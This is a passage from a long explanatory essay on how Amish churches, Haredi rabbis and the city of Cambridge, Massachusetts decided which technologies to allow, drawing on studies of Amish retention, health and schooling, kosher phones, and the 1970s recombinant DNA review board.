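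In Choy's model the church solves this indirectly. Limits on schooling and machinery lower what young people can earn, so those who stay Amish spend less time earning and more with their parents. The church can't see how much care a child gives, but it can see whether the child has left, and it presses parents to disinherit those who do. Disinheritance is a weak threat when parents have little to bequeath, but shunning adds a punishment that all the parents impose together. The published version, *Religious rules as a means of strengthening family ties* (Choy, 2020), contrasts this account with the dominant view among economists that religious rules mainly encourage cooperation between unrelated people.

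To test the model, he used the Holmes County Amish directory, which lists nearly every household except those of the Swartzentruber churches. He took the children aged 8 to 16 in the 1988 edition and looked them up in the 2010 edition, when they were 30 to 38. He traced 93 percent of them, or 3,611 people, of whom 14.6 percent had left the church. He measured family wealth by the 1988 value of their parents' buildings, which he took from county tax records.

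Children of richer parents left less often, as the model predicts. Choy writes that doubling the value of the buildings lowered the chance of leaving by 5 percentage points. If he used natural logarithms, as economists usually do, his coefficient of −0.052 implies a drop of about 3.6 points, which is still large when only about 15 percent leave. He found no such link for moving to another area, which no church forbids. He warns, though, that rich parents may also help their children move.

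He also compared affiliations, adjusting for wealth, occupation, age and sex. The chance of leaving was 7.8 percentage points higher in the Old Order than in the Andy Weaver churches, which shun most strictly, and 28.6 points higher in the New Order, which shuns least. He counts this as evidence against the club-good model. He argues that if strict rules screen people out, they should drive at least some kinds of people away, but he found the same ranking among boys and girls, farmers' children and others, and richer and poorer families. The Old Order and Andy Weaver churches hardly differed, though, for children whose parents owned no property.

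These comparisons are weaker than they look. The Andy Weaver churches began in the 1950s with families who wanted stricter shunning, and those families may raise children who are more likely to stay whatever the penalty. That would also be screening, but a generation earlier than Choy looked for it. Churches don't formally shun people who were never baptised, and the directory records whether a grown child belongs to the church but not whether he left before or after baptism. Wealth can also keep sons in the church without any threat, because a rich father can make Amish life more attractive by setting his son up with a farm or a shop. Choy has no data on wills or on time spent caring for parents, although his theory is about both.

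Choy's most interesting evidence comes from the Hutterites, another Anabaptist people who speak a German dialect and call their ideal *Gelassenheit*. They live in colonies of 70 to 150 people and own everything in common. Like the Amish, they restrict television, but they drive cars and farm with computerised, internet-connected machines. They also loosen family ties. Children spend most of the day in the colony's kindergarten from the age of two, and men, women and children sit apart at meals in the common dining hall. Choy argues that if the Amish refused tractors because of their beliefs alone, the Hutterites should refuse them too. Because a colony shares its harvest, all its members gain from any efficient machine and lose when parents put their own children first.

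This counts against the idea that Anabaptist belief alone rules out modern machinery, but it fits the usual Amish explanation about as well as it fits Choy's. If the Amish fear machines that let a household manage without its neighbours, then a tractor owned by the whole colony is much less of a threat. We can't tell from this comparison whether the Amish are protecting the ties between parents and children or those between neighbours, and they may well be protecting both.

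### How free the agreement is

The two accounts have different implications for consent. In the club-good example, every member gains from the prohibition, so all ten could vote for it knowing its effects. In Choy's model, lower wages always leave the children worse off, while the parents may gain. The people who approve the rules at the council meeting would then partly be using them to keep the next generation in the community. Choy thinks both parents and children would do better if the young could earn more and reliably promise to look after their parents, but such a promise can't be enforced.

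Choy writes that all adult members must agree to a district's rules. Because dissenters have nowhere else to go, this agreement is weaker consent than it sounds. A baptised member of an Andy Weaver church who objects to a rule has to weigh it against losing his place at his parents' table, so his agreement shows only that he finds the rule less bad than losing that place.

The Amish would reply that he chose this as an adult. Young people decide for themselves whether to be baptised, a choice about membership that most states don't offer their citizens, and those who decline face no formal shunning. But they face considerable pressure to accept, and in stricter churches members may "draw back" from someone who leaves even before baptism. By that age they have also been out of school for years, and most of the people they know are Amish. Choy found that 17.5 percent of boys and 11.9 percent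 of girls had left. He suggests that boys learn trades they can use anywhere, while girls mainly learn to run an Amish household. If he is right, some of the women who stayed did so because they had fewer ways to earn a living elsewhere, not because they liked the rules more than the men did.

Still, fear of losing one's family can't be the only reason members stay. A New Order member can join an evangelical church and still have Sunday dinner with his parents. When children leave the Old Order, some parents still rely on them to run errands by car. If penalties were all that kept people in, the New Order churches should have emptied, but probably only about a third of their children left. Choy describes the number who leave the Andy Weaver churches as very low, and the share who leave the New Order is 28.6 points higher.

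Smartphones offer another way to judge whether members accept a rule, because they are easy to hide. A member may do without a car because the neighbours would see one in the yard, but if he does without a smartphone that he could easily keep in a drawer, he has probably accepted the rule. Reports of secret phones therefore suggest that members of some churches agreed less about phones than their council meetings showed. They may also have agreed less about older rules, which they had little chance to break unseen.

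## What the Amish gain and what they pay

Elizabethtown College estimates that the Amish population grew by 32 percent between 2017 and 2026, and that at least 85 percent of Amish children join the church. Admirers of the Amish approach to technology often cite this kind of success, and churches that forbid cars can evidently thrive in a country where most people drive. But the Amish also have large families, a demanding faith and shared ancestry, and many of the people who liked the rules least have left. Any of these factors may explain good or bad outcomes among the Amish better than their technology rules do.

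### Large families and the children who stay

Most of the growth in the Amish population comes from births. In an interview published by Penn State, the demographer Cory Anderson describes an analysis of records on more than 263,000 Amish people, roughly 90 percent of the population. The average Amish woman has 6.1 children, compared with 1.5 for American women generally. Anderson found only 154 converts in the past seventy or eighty years.

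If Amish couples have an average of 6.1 children and 85 percent of those children stay, each couple raises about 5.2 Amish adults. With the same retention but the national birth rate, each couple would raise about 1.3, and the Amish population would shrink by more than a third each generation. At 6.1 children per couple, a church could maintain its size even if two-thirds of the children left, so growth alone is weak evidence of how content members are with the rules.

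The rules might still encourage large families. *Amish fertility in the United States* (Stone, Anderson and Thiehoff, 2025) identified probable Amish households in a Census Bureau survey covering 2000 to 2021. It estimated that a woman married throughout her childbearing years would have 8.4 children if she spoke Pennsylvania Dutch, the Amish dialect, and 11.2 if she also lived on a farm without a telephone. The estimate for American women in general was 4.1.

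Amish families without telephones probably have more children mostly because they belong to the strictest churches, not because they lack a telephone. Religion Watch's *Amish work ethic driving upward mobility?* (2024) reports on a comparison of 37,000 Amish households by Matthew Conrad of the University of Connecticut. He found the most children among the very strict Swartzentruber Amish, whether or not they farmed, so a need for farm hands can't be the whole explanation. Kraybill, Johnson-Weiner and Nolt suggest that couples in more liberal churches are more willing to plan their families because they are used to controlling their circumstances. If so, the same outlook may lead people to refuse both machines and contraception.

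Stricter churches also keep more of their children. *The Retention of Young People by the Quakers and the Amish* reports that in Ohio in 2005, the Andy Weaver churches kept 97 percent, the Old Order 86 percent and the New Order 60 percent. The Associated Press article *New research shows diversity among US Amish groups* cites the 2013 book by Kraybill and his co-authors, which found that the more traditional Amish lost fewer than 6 percent of their children and the most progressive lost about half. Traditional families had nine or ten children and progressive ones just over half as many.

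If traditional couples typically have 9.5 children and progressive couples have 5, a traditional couple raises about 8.9 children who stay Amish as adults, and a progressive couple about 2.5. Differences in births and in retention contribute almost equally to that gap. If the gap lasts, a growing share of the Amish will belong to the churches that refuse the most technology, even if no church changes its rules.

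Strict churches may keep more of their young people for reasons other than refusing machines. They tend to live in more secluded places, and some, like the Andy Weaver churches, also shun people who leave more severely. Kraybill told the Associated Press that progressive Amish families live much like members of similar churches that permit cars, so leaving is a smaller change for their children. A New Order man who joins one of those churches is counted as having left the Amish, though he may keep most of his faith.

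The Geauga settlement in northeast Ohio became less strict about work, and fewer of its children left the Amish. *Key Decisions in the Lives of the Old Order Amish* (Greksa and Korbin, 2002) used a 1993 directory to trace 3,768 grown children from the settlement. The table shows how many were no longer Amish.

| Born | Men no longer Amish | Women no longer Amish |
|---|---|---|
| 1928–1937 | 32.6% | 30.3% |
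| 1938–1947 | 16.5% | 18.3% |
| 1948–1957 | 13.1% | 9.0% |
| 1958–1967 | 4.9% | 4.9% |

Factory work had once been grounds for excommunication. But between 1973 and 1993, the share of household heads who farmed fell from 31 to 17 percent, while more men took jobs in factories, lumber yards and construction. Young people were meeting more outsiders just when they had to decide about baptism, yet fewer of them left the Amish.

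Greksa and Korbin suggest that Amish symbols set members apart more clearly than before because the outside world had changed so much. Young people who worked among outsiders could also judge both ways of life for themselves. The 1972 ruling on schooling may have contributed to the last drop in the table, since people born from 1958 onwards turned 14 after it, but it can't explain the earlier drops. Parents gave no information about 29 percent of those counted as leavers, so some may be Amish elsewhere, but they are too few to explain the fall from about 30 percent to 5.

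Losses were also concentrated in certain families. Of the 674 families with grown children, 22 had lost four or more of them, and these 22 accounted for 37 percent of all leavers. At least one younger child left in 60 percent of families where the eldest had left, compared with 15 percent where the eldest had stayed. The families all lived in the same settlement under broadly similar rules about machines, so the rules are unlikely to explain much of the difference. Parents probably matter more, and so may a brother outside who can offer a bed and explain how to get a driving licence.

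Researchers disagree about whether farming keeps children Amish. In Geauga, families with a father in a factory or in construction were slightly less likely than farming families to have had a child leave the Amish. An older study of Lancaster County found that the children of non-farmers were 5.7 times as likely to leave as the children of farmers. The Geauga comparison may understate how likely factory and construction workers' children were to leave, because it does not adjust for how many children in each family were old enough to do so. If these workers were younger than the farmers, they would have had fewer children of that age.

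### Business and mutual aid

Erik Wesner's book *Success Made Simple* (2010) popularised the claim that about 95 percent of new Amish businesses last at least five years, while only about half of new American businesses do. But an Amish shop can survive more easily than most firms. An owner who works beside his house, with his children's help and little rent, can stay open on a small income. If he gives up and takes a job in his cousin's shop, the failure may go unrecorded.

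Harvard economists have produced better income figures for Holmes County, Ohio. Between 2005 and 2019, average household income there rose 24 percent among 27-year-olds who had grown up in lower-income homes, from roughly $36,000 to $45,000 in 2023 dollars. Religion Watch notes that this was the largest relative rise in any American county. The figures combine Amish and non-Amish people, so they don't show how much of the gain went to the Amish.

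Mark Partridge, an economist at Ohio State University, attributes much of the county's success to an "extreme networking effect", in which companies and cousins routinely help one another. He adds that people don't have to be Amish to build such networks. If he is right, the ban on cars may help by keeping relatives close together, but a town whose residents drive might get some of the same benefit from a good chamber of commerce.

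Amish churches share large hospital bills through their own plans, and neighbours rebuild a family's barn after a fire. The club-good theory predicts that burdensome rules will make people more willing to help each other in these ways. But the Hutterites, who drive cars and use computers, share far more than the Amish do. Mutual aid evidently doesn't require giving up these technologies, though it may require a shared faith and a small community.

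### Longer lives and more walking

*Living the Good Life?* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2012) compared about 2,000 Lancaster Amish people born between 1890 and 1921 with 5,079 people of similar age in the Framingham Heart Study, which has followed residents of a Massachusetts town since 1948. Among those who reached 30, Amish men lived about three years longer than Framingham men, but Amish women lived no longer than Framingham women.

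Hard work without machines may have helped the men, but they may also have benefited from avoiding cigarettes, which many American men of that generation smoked. Fewer American women smoked, which would explain why Amish women had no advantage. Amish women may also have gained from an active life and lost as much from having so many children. The study can't separate these explanations.

The Lancaster Amish also used hospitals much less. From 2002 to 2004, the yearly rate of hospital discharges after treatment for heart and circulatory disease was 37 per 10,000 Amish men, compared with 273 per 10,000 white American men. Mitchell and colleagues think this is mainly because of Amish customs about when to seek care, including their refusal of commercial insurance, and partly because the Amish have no cars. The figures therefore don't show that the Amish have less heart disease.

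The rules affect exercise more directly, since someone without a car has to walk, cycle or harness a horse. *Physical activity in an Old Order Amish community* (2004) tracked 98 adults in a farming community in southern Ontario, who wore pedometers for a week. The men averaged about 18,400 steps a day and the women about 14,200. In a study in Ohio Appalachia that included non-Amish neighbours, Amish men walked about 11,400 steps a day and the other men about 7,600. The gap between Amish men in Ontario and Ohio suggests that work matters as well as the rules. A man who walks behind a plough may take far more steps than one who works at a bench, even if both follow the same *Ordnung*.

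Ancestry complicates all the health comparisons. According to *Exonic Variation and Its Clinical Impact in 7221 Old Order Amish*, just 128 founders account for over 95 percent of the average genome among the Lancaster Amish. Because they descend from so few people, they share some unusual genes, and many inherited diseases that are rare elsewhere are common among them. About one in twenty of the Lancaster Amish also carry a helpful variant, which lowers the level of fat in their blood and seems to protect their arteries, regardless of which technologies they use.

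### The asthma comparison

The Hutterites are a better comparison because they resemble the Amish in ancestry, diet and family size but farm with modern machinery. Earlier surveys found asthma in 5.2 percent of Amish schoolchildren and 21.3 percent of Hutterite schoolchildren. *Innate Immunity and Asthma Risk in Amish and Hutterite Farm Children* (Stein, Hrusch and colleagues, 2016) investigated the cause by comparing 30 Amish children in Indiana with 30 Hutterite children of the same ages in South Dakota. Six of the Hutterite children had asthma, and none of the Amish did. Genetic tests confirmed that the two groups were very similar.

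The researchers then collected dust from ten homes in each community. The Amish dust contained 6.8 times as much endotoxin, a substance from the outer walls of certain bacteria, and the children's immune cells also differed. They next put dust extracts into the noses of mice they had made allergic to egg protein. Amish dust protected the mice against asthma-like reactions, while Hutterite dust made their airways more reactive. Amish dust did not protect mice that lacked two molecules the immune system uses to respond to microbes.

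This comparison comes closer than the others to isolating an effect of Amish farming. The mouse experiments are especially useful because religion and choice of home can't affect their results, but they test the effects of the dust, not of the *Ordnung*. *Harnessing the Farm Effect*, a later review, points out that Amish families live close to their barns and often do the chores together, whereas Hutterite farms are frequently away from the houses, and only men and older boys work on them. Children might therefore be just as well protected in a church that allowed tractors but kept the cows near the house, and Amish children might lose the protection if their family, without breaking any rule, gave up its cows for a factory wage.

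Keeping horses helped prevent asthma, but no church chose them for that reason. The benefit was luck, so a good result is not always evidence of a wise decision.

### School until fourteen

Three fathers in Green County, Wisconsin, refused to send their children, aged 14 and 15, to high school. State law required attendance until 16, and a court fined each man five dollars. In 1972, in *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, the Supreme Court sided with the fathers. It accepted that high school would endanger the Amish way of life and that one or two more years of school would do little to prepare children for that life. The state argued that young people who later left the community would be badly equipped for life outside it, but the Court saw no evidence that they would become a burden on society.

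Justice William Douglas objected that the Court had considered the parents' wishes without asking what the children wanted. Only one of the three children had testified. He wrote that a child might want to be a pianist, an astronaut or an oceanographer, and would have to break with Amish tradition to become one.

In 2013 about 55,000 children attended some 2,000 private Amish schools. Amish children seem to learn well in the years they attend school. The Associated Press reports that they scored above the state average on standardised tests in Indiana and Iowa, the two states for which Kraybill and his co-authors had data. The main educational loss therefore comes after eighth grade, in the subjects and professions that Amish teenagers never get to try.

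It is hard to say how much income the Amish lose by leaving school early. American adults who worked full time without having finished high school earned a median of $738 a week in 2024, about a fifth less than high school graduates. But most of those people had dropped out of a system that expected them to finish. An Amish boy who leaves school at 14 usually learns a trade from relatives, and he may later get customers and a loan through them. As long as he stays Amish, employers in his community won't ask for a diploma. If he leaves the community, he competes with people who have one, so the national figures are probably a better guide to the earnings of those who leave than of those who stay.

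Limited schooling makes leaving harder, which may be part of the reason so many Amish stay. The retention rate, which looks like a benefit of Amish life, may partly reflect that difficulty.

### Buggies and farm accidents

The rule against owning cars puts Amish families at risk of being hit by faster traffic while riding in buggies. A driver doing 55 miles an hour who comes up behind a buggy doing 10 will close a gap of 500 feet in under eight seconds. If the vehicle ahead were a car doing 45, the driver would have 34 seconds to react. Anderson studied crash reports from Pennsylvania and found that common collisions included cars running into buggies from behind and cars hitting them while overtaking.

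Some churches have added to the risk. Swartzentruber members in Kentucky would not mark their buggies with the orange triangle used for slow vehicles, because they considered it too gaudy and did not want to trust a worldly symbol for protection. Several went to jail in 2011 after refusing to pay their fines. The following year the state legislature allowed them to use reflective tape instead.

Even so, Amish adults go to hospital for injuries less often than white Americans do. Mitchell and colleagues counted 28 discharges a year for injury or poisoning per 10,000 Amish men in Lancaster County, compared with 87 per 10,000 white American men. For women the figures were 21 and 100. These numbers leave out people who died before reaching a hospital, and the Amish may treat some injuries at home that would send others to the emergency room. Amish people also travel fewer miles, so buggies could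 cause fewer injuries a year than cars even if they are more dangerous per mile.

The study also left out everyone under 25, although children do much of the work on Amish farms. Children are known to suffer serious falls through hay holes, the openings in a barn floor used to drop feed to the animals below. These falls have more to do with old barns and young workers than with rules about machines, and covering the holes would not violate any *Ordnung*.

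### The measles outbreak of 2014

In 2014, unvaccinated Amish men who had gone to the Philippines to help after a typhoon brought measles home to Ohio. Gastañaduy and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2016 that the outbreak lasted four months and infected 383 people, 99 percent of whom were Amish. About 14 percent of people in the affected Amish households had received at least one dose of the vaccine, compared with more than 88 percent of other Ohioans.

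About two-thirds of the infections spread within households, where large families made transmission easy. The outbreak still infected only about 1 percent of the settlement, partly because health workers vaccinated more than 10,000 people. Many Amish people evidently accepted the vaccine once measles was nearby.

Amish churches don't generally forbid vaccination, so the measles outbreak did not result from the technology rules. When Wenger and colleagues surveyed Amish parents in Holmes County for a 2011 article, 14 percent had refused all vaccines for their children, and most of them feared side effects. In a second survey of Amish parents in northeast Ohio, published in 2021, more than half had refused all vaccines. Fear of vaccines seems to have grown after the outbreak, even though the outbreak had shown how dangerous measles can be.

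Other settlements may differ. Stein and colleagues list high childhood vaccination rates among the similarities between the Amish of Indiana and the Hutterites of South Dakota. A single national figure for the Amish would hide this variation, just as it would for their use of machines.

Amish communities also leave vaccination to each family, although one family's choice affects the others, much as a choice about telephones or cars does. The churches could discuss vaccination at a council meeting, as they do those technologies, but they mostly don't. This suggests that they focus more on technologies that could draw members apart than on those that protect them from a common danger.

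### Women

Because only men can be ministers, men control the agenda and lead the discipline. The strict limits on machines in the home fall mostly on married women, while the looser rules in shops and on building sites mostly benefit men. A furniture maker may use the latest pneumatic tools while his wife cooks without a mixer. But far more churches allow motorised washing machines than tractors in the field.

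Large families take more of women's time and health than any of these rules do. Mitchell and colleagues found that Lancaster Amish women went to hospital with complications of pregnancy and childbirth about three times as often as other white women. They also had at least three times as many children, so each birth was probably about as safe as other white women's.

A 2020 investigation by the journalist Sarah McClure for *Cosmopolitan* and Type Investigations found 52 official cases of child sexual assault among the Amish in seven states over two decades. Women told her that their churches had shunned abusers for a few weeks and then expected the victims to forgive them. Nobody knows how common this abuse is, or whether it is more common than elsewhere, because cases that never reach the police aren't recorded. Restrictions on telephones and cars don't cause the abuse, but they leave girls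 with fewer ways to get help.

If women found the system harder to bear than men did, they might leave more often. In Holmes County, fewer women than men left, which Choy attributes to women having fewer ways to earn a living elsewhere. That explanation doesn't fit Geauga well. Women there also had fewer jobs open to them, but 8.0 percent of grown daughters were no longer Amish, close to the 8.5 percent of grown sons.

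### People who leave

People who leave before baptism are not shunned, but they may start out with only eight years of schooling, no driving licence and, in some cases, no Social Security number. Anderson told Penn State that most people who leave stay close to Amish populations. This could mean they remain on good terms with their relatives, or that they have few contacts and little work elsewhere.

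Torah Bontrager left an Amish community at 15 and later graduated from Columbia University. She campaigns against the *Yoder* ruling and in 2022 published an article on what she calls its "six foundational problems". People who write articles and memoirs about leaving are unlikely to be typical of those who leave, many of whom join a nearby church and keep working in construction. But surveys of current members are biased in the other direction, because they leave out everyone who left. If the unhappiest tenth of a community leaves, its average happiness rises even though nobody's life has improved.

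A fair account of Amish life would include everyone born into it, even those who left. Researchers have studied this whole group to see who stays, but not yet to measure income, health or happiness. They should be able to, because the directories used by Choy and by Greksa and Korbin list grown children who left as well as those who stayed.

### Good outcomes and good decisions

None of this research measures how well the churches decide. The Andy Weaver churches forbid milking machines and keep 97 percent of their children, but they might keep just as many if they allowed the machines. Comparing affiliations with each other shows the effect of the rules better than comparing the Amish with other Americans, because the affiliations share a faith, a language and many ancestors. But they differ in shunning, family size and seclusion as well as in which machines they allow.

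To judge a district's decision, someone would have to know what the district expected to happen. Before a vote on e-bikes, for example, members could write down what they feared, such as fewer visits to relatives, fewer families with a horse, or more young people leaving, and then count these a few years later. The Amish do something like this informally when they watch an early user, but they don't record their predictions, so no one can tell how often they are right.

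A district might also make a good decision that leads to injuries. Members know that cars hit buggies, and they may have decided that living near one another is worth the risk. An outsider who values safety more would call this a mistake, and a more accurate count of crashes wouldn't settle the disagreement.

### Who trains the surgeon?

Critics say the Amish can refuse technology only because everyone else has accepted it. *Health Needs Assessment of Five Pennsylvania Plain Populations* observes that the Amish and similar groups use modern medicine but have no health care providers of their own, because they restrict education. In Lancaster County, many families with inherited diseases go to the Clinic for Special Children, which a non-Amish doctor, Holmes Morton, founded in 1989. The clinic relies on laboratory methods developed by scientists who stayed in school for twenty years or more.

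The Amish depend on outsiders in many other ways. Outsiders design their diesel engines, buy much of their furniture, and drive the vans that take Amish crews to work. The Amish refuse to fight, so they rely on outsiders to serve in the army and police forces that protect them. Wetmore pointed out that outsiders also try new technologies first and suffer the consequences when something goes wrong.

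The usual reply is that the Amish pay their way. They pay income and sales taxes, as well as property taxes that help fund public schools most of their children don't attend. According to Mitchell and colleagues, the Old Order Amish generally insure themselves as a group and don't take part in Medicare or Medicaid, the government health programmes for older and poorer Americans. They also care for their own elderly.

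The Amish have one large exemption. Since 1965, self-employed Amish people have been able to opt out of Social Security, the public pension system, and of the taxes that fund it and Medicare. In 1988 Congress extended this to Amish employees of Amish employers. An exempt carpenter with a profit of $50,000 saves about $7,000 a year but gives up the benefits. Aaron Renn, a writer quoted in Religion Watch, doubts that the public will keep tolerating such exemptions as the Amish become richer and more numerous.

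The reply deals fairly well with the complaint that the Amish are freeloaders, since a patient who pays a surgeon in full owes the surgeon nothing more. But it doesn't show that other people could live as the Amish do. Somebody has to train as a surgeon, and no Amish church would let a young member do that. The Amish are roughly one in 800 Americans, so medical research continues much the same without them, but if everyone in the country left school at 14, there would soon be no hospitals for the Amish to use.

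Most communities depend on others. A fishing village may have no surgeon either, and that is no reason for its people to stop fishing. But a fisherman's daughter, unlike an Amish child, can go to medical school and then return to live in her community.

The strength of the criticism depends on what the Amish are refusing. It is strongest against the limits on schooling. It applies partly to the ban on owning cars, which is much easier to live with when neighbours own cars and will drive for a fee. The refusal of television hardly depends on outsiders at all, because a whole country could do without television, as every country once did, and still have surgeons.

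## Rabbinical approval of phones and city review of laboratories and surveillance

Ultra-Orthodox Jews in Israel, like the Amish, limit technology to live apart from the surrounding society. But senior rabbis decide which phones members may use, and ordinary members have no vote. In several American cities, residents who don't share a religion have had to decide whether scientists may splice genes near their homes or whether the police may track their cars.

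### Phones that rabbis approve

The ultra-Orthodox, or Haredim, live by a strict reading of Jewish law and made up about 9 percent of Israel's adults in 2015. Their rabbis at first banned the internet outright. *Haredi Society and the Internet*, which the Israeli research institute INSS published in 2022, describes how the rabbis then relaxed the ban. They let some individuals go online to earn a living, and later accepted filtered connections for home computers, again only for work.

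Al-Monitor (2016) reports that the ultra-Orthodox set up a rabbinical council on media matters in 2004. The Times of Israel's *‘Kosher’ phone freedom policy changes are hard to swallow for ultra-Orthodox rabbis* reports that the Rabbinical Committee for Communications worked with Israel's three major mobile operators to create the "kosher" phone. It makes calls but has no texting, camera, video, radio or internet. Kosher phones have numbers that begin with reserved digits, and they can't call or receive calls from numbers the committee considers unacceptable.

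The reserved digits make phone rules easier to enforce, which has been difficult for Amish churches since phones became small enough to hide. Anyone who has a Haredi man's number can tell whether it belongs to a kosher phone. A school can require a kosher number before admitting his child, and another family can check his number before agreeing to a marriage. Operators, schools and families enforce the committee's decisions, so it needs no inspectors. *Do mobile phone numbers have politics?* (2025), a study of the ultra-Orthodox, found that people saw the numbers as instruments of economic, political and cultural power.

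A kosher number shows that someone owns an approved phone, but it doesn't rule out a second one. He can give the school that number and keep a smartphone at home. Some people do keep a second phone, but it is hard to say how many because they have good reason not to admit it in a survey.

Israel's Central Bureau of Statistics found in 2020 that 61 percent of the ultra-Orthodox used the internet, but 70 percent had no mobile phone with internet access and 85 percent did not use social networks. A research company that specialises in the Haredi public estimated in 2021 that about 78 percent of home connections had a filter. INSS concludes that the rabbis' approach has largely worked, because most people who go online stay within limits the rabbis accept. That conclusion is open to doubt, because more than a fifth of home connections had no filter and survey respondents may not admit to things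 their rabbis forbid.

In 2014 two leading rabbis permitted phones with filtered internet for work, which open email, WhatsApp and approved websites. The share of Haredim with mobile internet then doubled, from 15 percent to 30 percent in 2020. INSS counts this growth as use that the rabbis had approved. But smartphones were spreading everywhere in those years, so the rabbis may only have permitted what many people were about to do anyway.

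The outright ban on the internet has failed. The Israel Internet Association's *Internet and The Ultra-Orthodox Community In Israel* (2022) surveyed 795 people by telephone, and about 80 percent said they used the internet in their daily lives. The Times of Israel notes that the rabbis had more success banning television and secular newspapers. That may be because few people need a television to earn a living.

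### The dispute over the committee's power

Critics have accused the committee of acting arbitrarily, and sometimes for reasons unrelated to its job. In August 2020 the communications minister, Yoaz Hendel, proposed requiring the committee to publish the list of numbers it blocked and explain each decision. He also proposed letting customers use a kosher SIM card, and so a kosher number, in an ordinary phone. A father could then give his children's school a kosher number and answer calls to it on a smartphone.

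The rabbis and their political allies were furious about the reform, which was due to take effect on 31 July 2022. KTVZ, an American broadcaster, quotes one rabbi who called it "worse than the Holocaust". Hendel replied that kosher phones were "a kind of monopoly, outside of law and order". INSS doubted that coercion would work, because the Haredim tend to harden their positions when the state tries to change them.

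The proposal to let people move their numbers to any phone would have removed the community's main way of checking what its members use, while the proposal to publish the blocked numbers would have kept that check and made only the committee's decisions public. INSS opposed ending the reserved numbers but agreed that the committee's secrecy needed a remedy.

Secrecy is a particular problem here because the rabbis have a stake in the outcome. Haredim can use WhatsApp groups to criticise their rabbis or seek guidance elsewhere, so a committee that blocks these groups also protects rabbis from criticism. An Amish bishop may have a similar interest, but he needs the members' agreement to change a rule, and they can see what he is asking them to give up.

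### What Amish and ultra-Orthodox women say

*Negotiating agency* (Neriya-Ben Shahar, 2017) compared 40 Old Order Amish women in Lancaster County with 42 ultra-Orthodox women in Israel. Nearly all of them (39 Amish and 40 ultra-Orthodox) said that browsing the internet did not fit their community's values, and women in both groups linked it to Satan. But only 8 of the Amish women had ever used the internet, compared with 21 of the ultra-Orthodox women.

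Work probably explains that gap, since belief can't. The ultra-Orthodox women had an average of 14 years of education, compared with 8 for the Amish, and used the internet mostly for their jobs. Ultra-Orthodox society expects men to devote themselves to religious study, so many families depend on the wife's income. The Amish have kept to farms, workshops and building sites where most people can do without a computer. How firmly a community can refuse a technology seems to depend partly on how its members make a living.

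Neriya-Ben Shahar also asked the women which they would choose if their community allowed television, radio or the internet. Sixteen of the Amish and 18 of the ultra-Orthodox women would have chosen none, though more than half of each group would have chosen one. One ultra-Orthodox woman wrote that she didn't need a rabbi to prohibit or permit, because she could understand the damage herself. The women who chose none seem to accept the limits for their own reasons, which would be hard to tell from their obedience alone.

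The study is small, and its participants recruited one another through acquaintances. Assistants from the women's own communities handed out the questionnaires, usually in the women's homes. The answers were anonymous, but some women may still have answered as they thought a good member would.

Neriya-Ben Shahar argues that Amish and ultra-Orthodox women earn respect by going without the internet. She writes that they gain status from what they do not have or use, unlike members of most societies, who gain it from what they own. When children complained that their friends' families allowed more, mothers in both communities answered that those families only called themselves Amish or ultra-Orthodox. A mother who wants to be admired for her piety therefore has a reason to be stricter than the rules require, even if nobody would punish her for breaking them.

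### Gene splicing in Cambridge, Massachusetts

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that a modified microbe might escape and cause disease. Scientists met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to discuss precautions. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency that funds much American biomedical research, issued guidelines. These ranked laboratories from P1, with the fewest physical barriers, to P4, with the most.

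Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, a crowded city. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) recounts that the university announced a public meeting in a newspaper's classified advertisements, without mentioning recombinant DNA, and few people came. A local weekly's cover story, "Biohazards at Harvard", then reached the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who enjoyed fighting the university and had once proposed paving Harvard Yard for parking.

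The city council held two crowded hearings. On 7 July it voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium, according to *Current Opinion*, from the left-wing scientists' group Science for the People. The group reports that the moratorium covered only P3 and P4 experiments, while Scheffler describes it as a halt to all recombinant DNA work. The narrower version is more likely, because the council's new review board had to consider only P3 research. The council later extended the moratorium by three months.

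The city manager, James Sullivan, chose the board and explained his reasoning in a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976). He expected a panel of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens to split into camps competing for the neutral members. He thought a panel of scientists would be no better, because the scientists were quarrelling and few people who understood the subject had an open mind. He therefore appointed residents from different walks of life, including a nun who worked for a hospital board, a structural engineer, a former mayor, a public health nurse and a specialist in infectious diseases.

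The board could hire consultants and request laboratory plans and reports from the universities' safety committees, but it could only advise. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*, the board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours. It decided unanimously that the research could go ahead, with somewhat stricter safeguards than the NIH required.

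Scheffler writes that the board saw itself as a citizens' court and wanted proof of safety "beyond all reasonable doubt". Hardly any research could meet that standard if it were taken literally, and the board's extra precautions suggest that some doubt remained. The members also left aside the philosophical questions that genetic engineering raised. They did not have to settle whether moving genes between species violated God's law, as some people in Cambridge thought.

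Its main recommendations became law in Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977). P3 experiments had to use organisms that the NIH had certified as unlikely to spread. Laboratories had to train their staff, test modified organisms for resistance to common antibiotics, and try to find out whether any of the organisms had survived in workers' intestines. They also had to report to the city any unusual illnesses among workers. A new Cambridge Biohazards Committee would review every proposal and visit the laboratories. The fine for a violation was $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close the laboratory.

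The ordinance banned experiments that needed more protection than this. If the NIH relaxed the federal rules by moving an experiment to a lower safety level, the city's committee still had to approve the change. The council passed the ordinance 9–0 on 7 February 1977, and even Vellucci, who had wanted a ban, voted for it. The Harvard Crimson reported that the board had impressed both George Wald and Matthew Meselson, Harvard scientists on opposite sides of the dispute.

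The city's restrictions disrupted some researchers' work. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT, complained to his provost that the city forbade work the NIH allowed. Harvard's biologists had to borrow bench space elsewhere until their own laboratory was ready. The chemist Walter Gilbert, who feared delays in Cambridge, took an important cloning experiment to Porton Down, a British biological warfare research centre.

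The board may also have missed a serious danger. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who worked with Gilbert at the time, told The Harvard Crimson that people had talked almost entirely about accidents and ignored bioterrorism. The board carefully answered the city manager's questions about containment, monitoring and accidents at P3 laboratories, but nobody had asked it to consider bioterrorism.

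### The biotechnology companies that came anyway

The rules nearly disappeared once the argument died down. By spring 1979 the Biohazards Committee had lost too many members to enforce them, and a 1978 ordinance had repealed them by mistake. Biogen, a young biotechnology company that wanted to open a laboratory in the city, pointed out the error in 1980.

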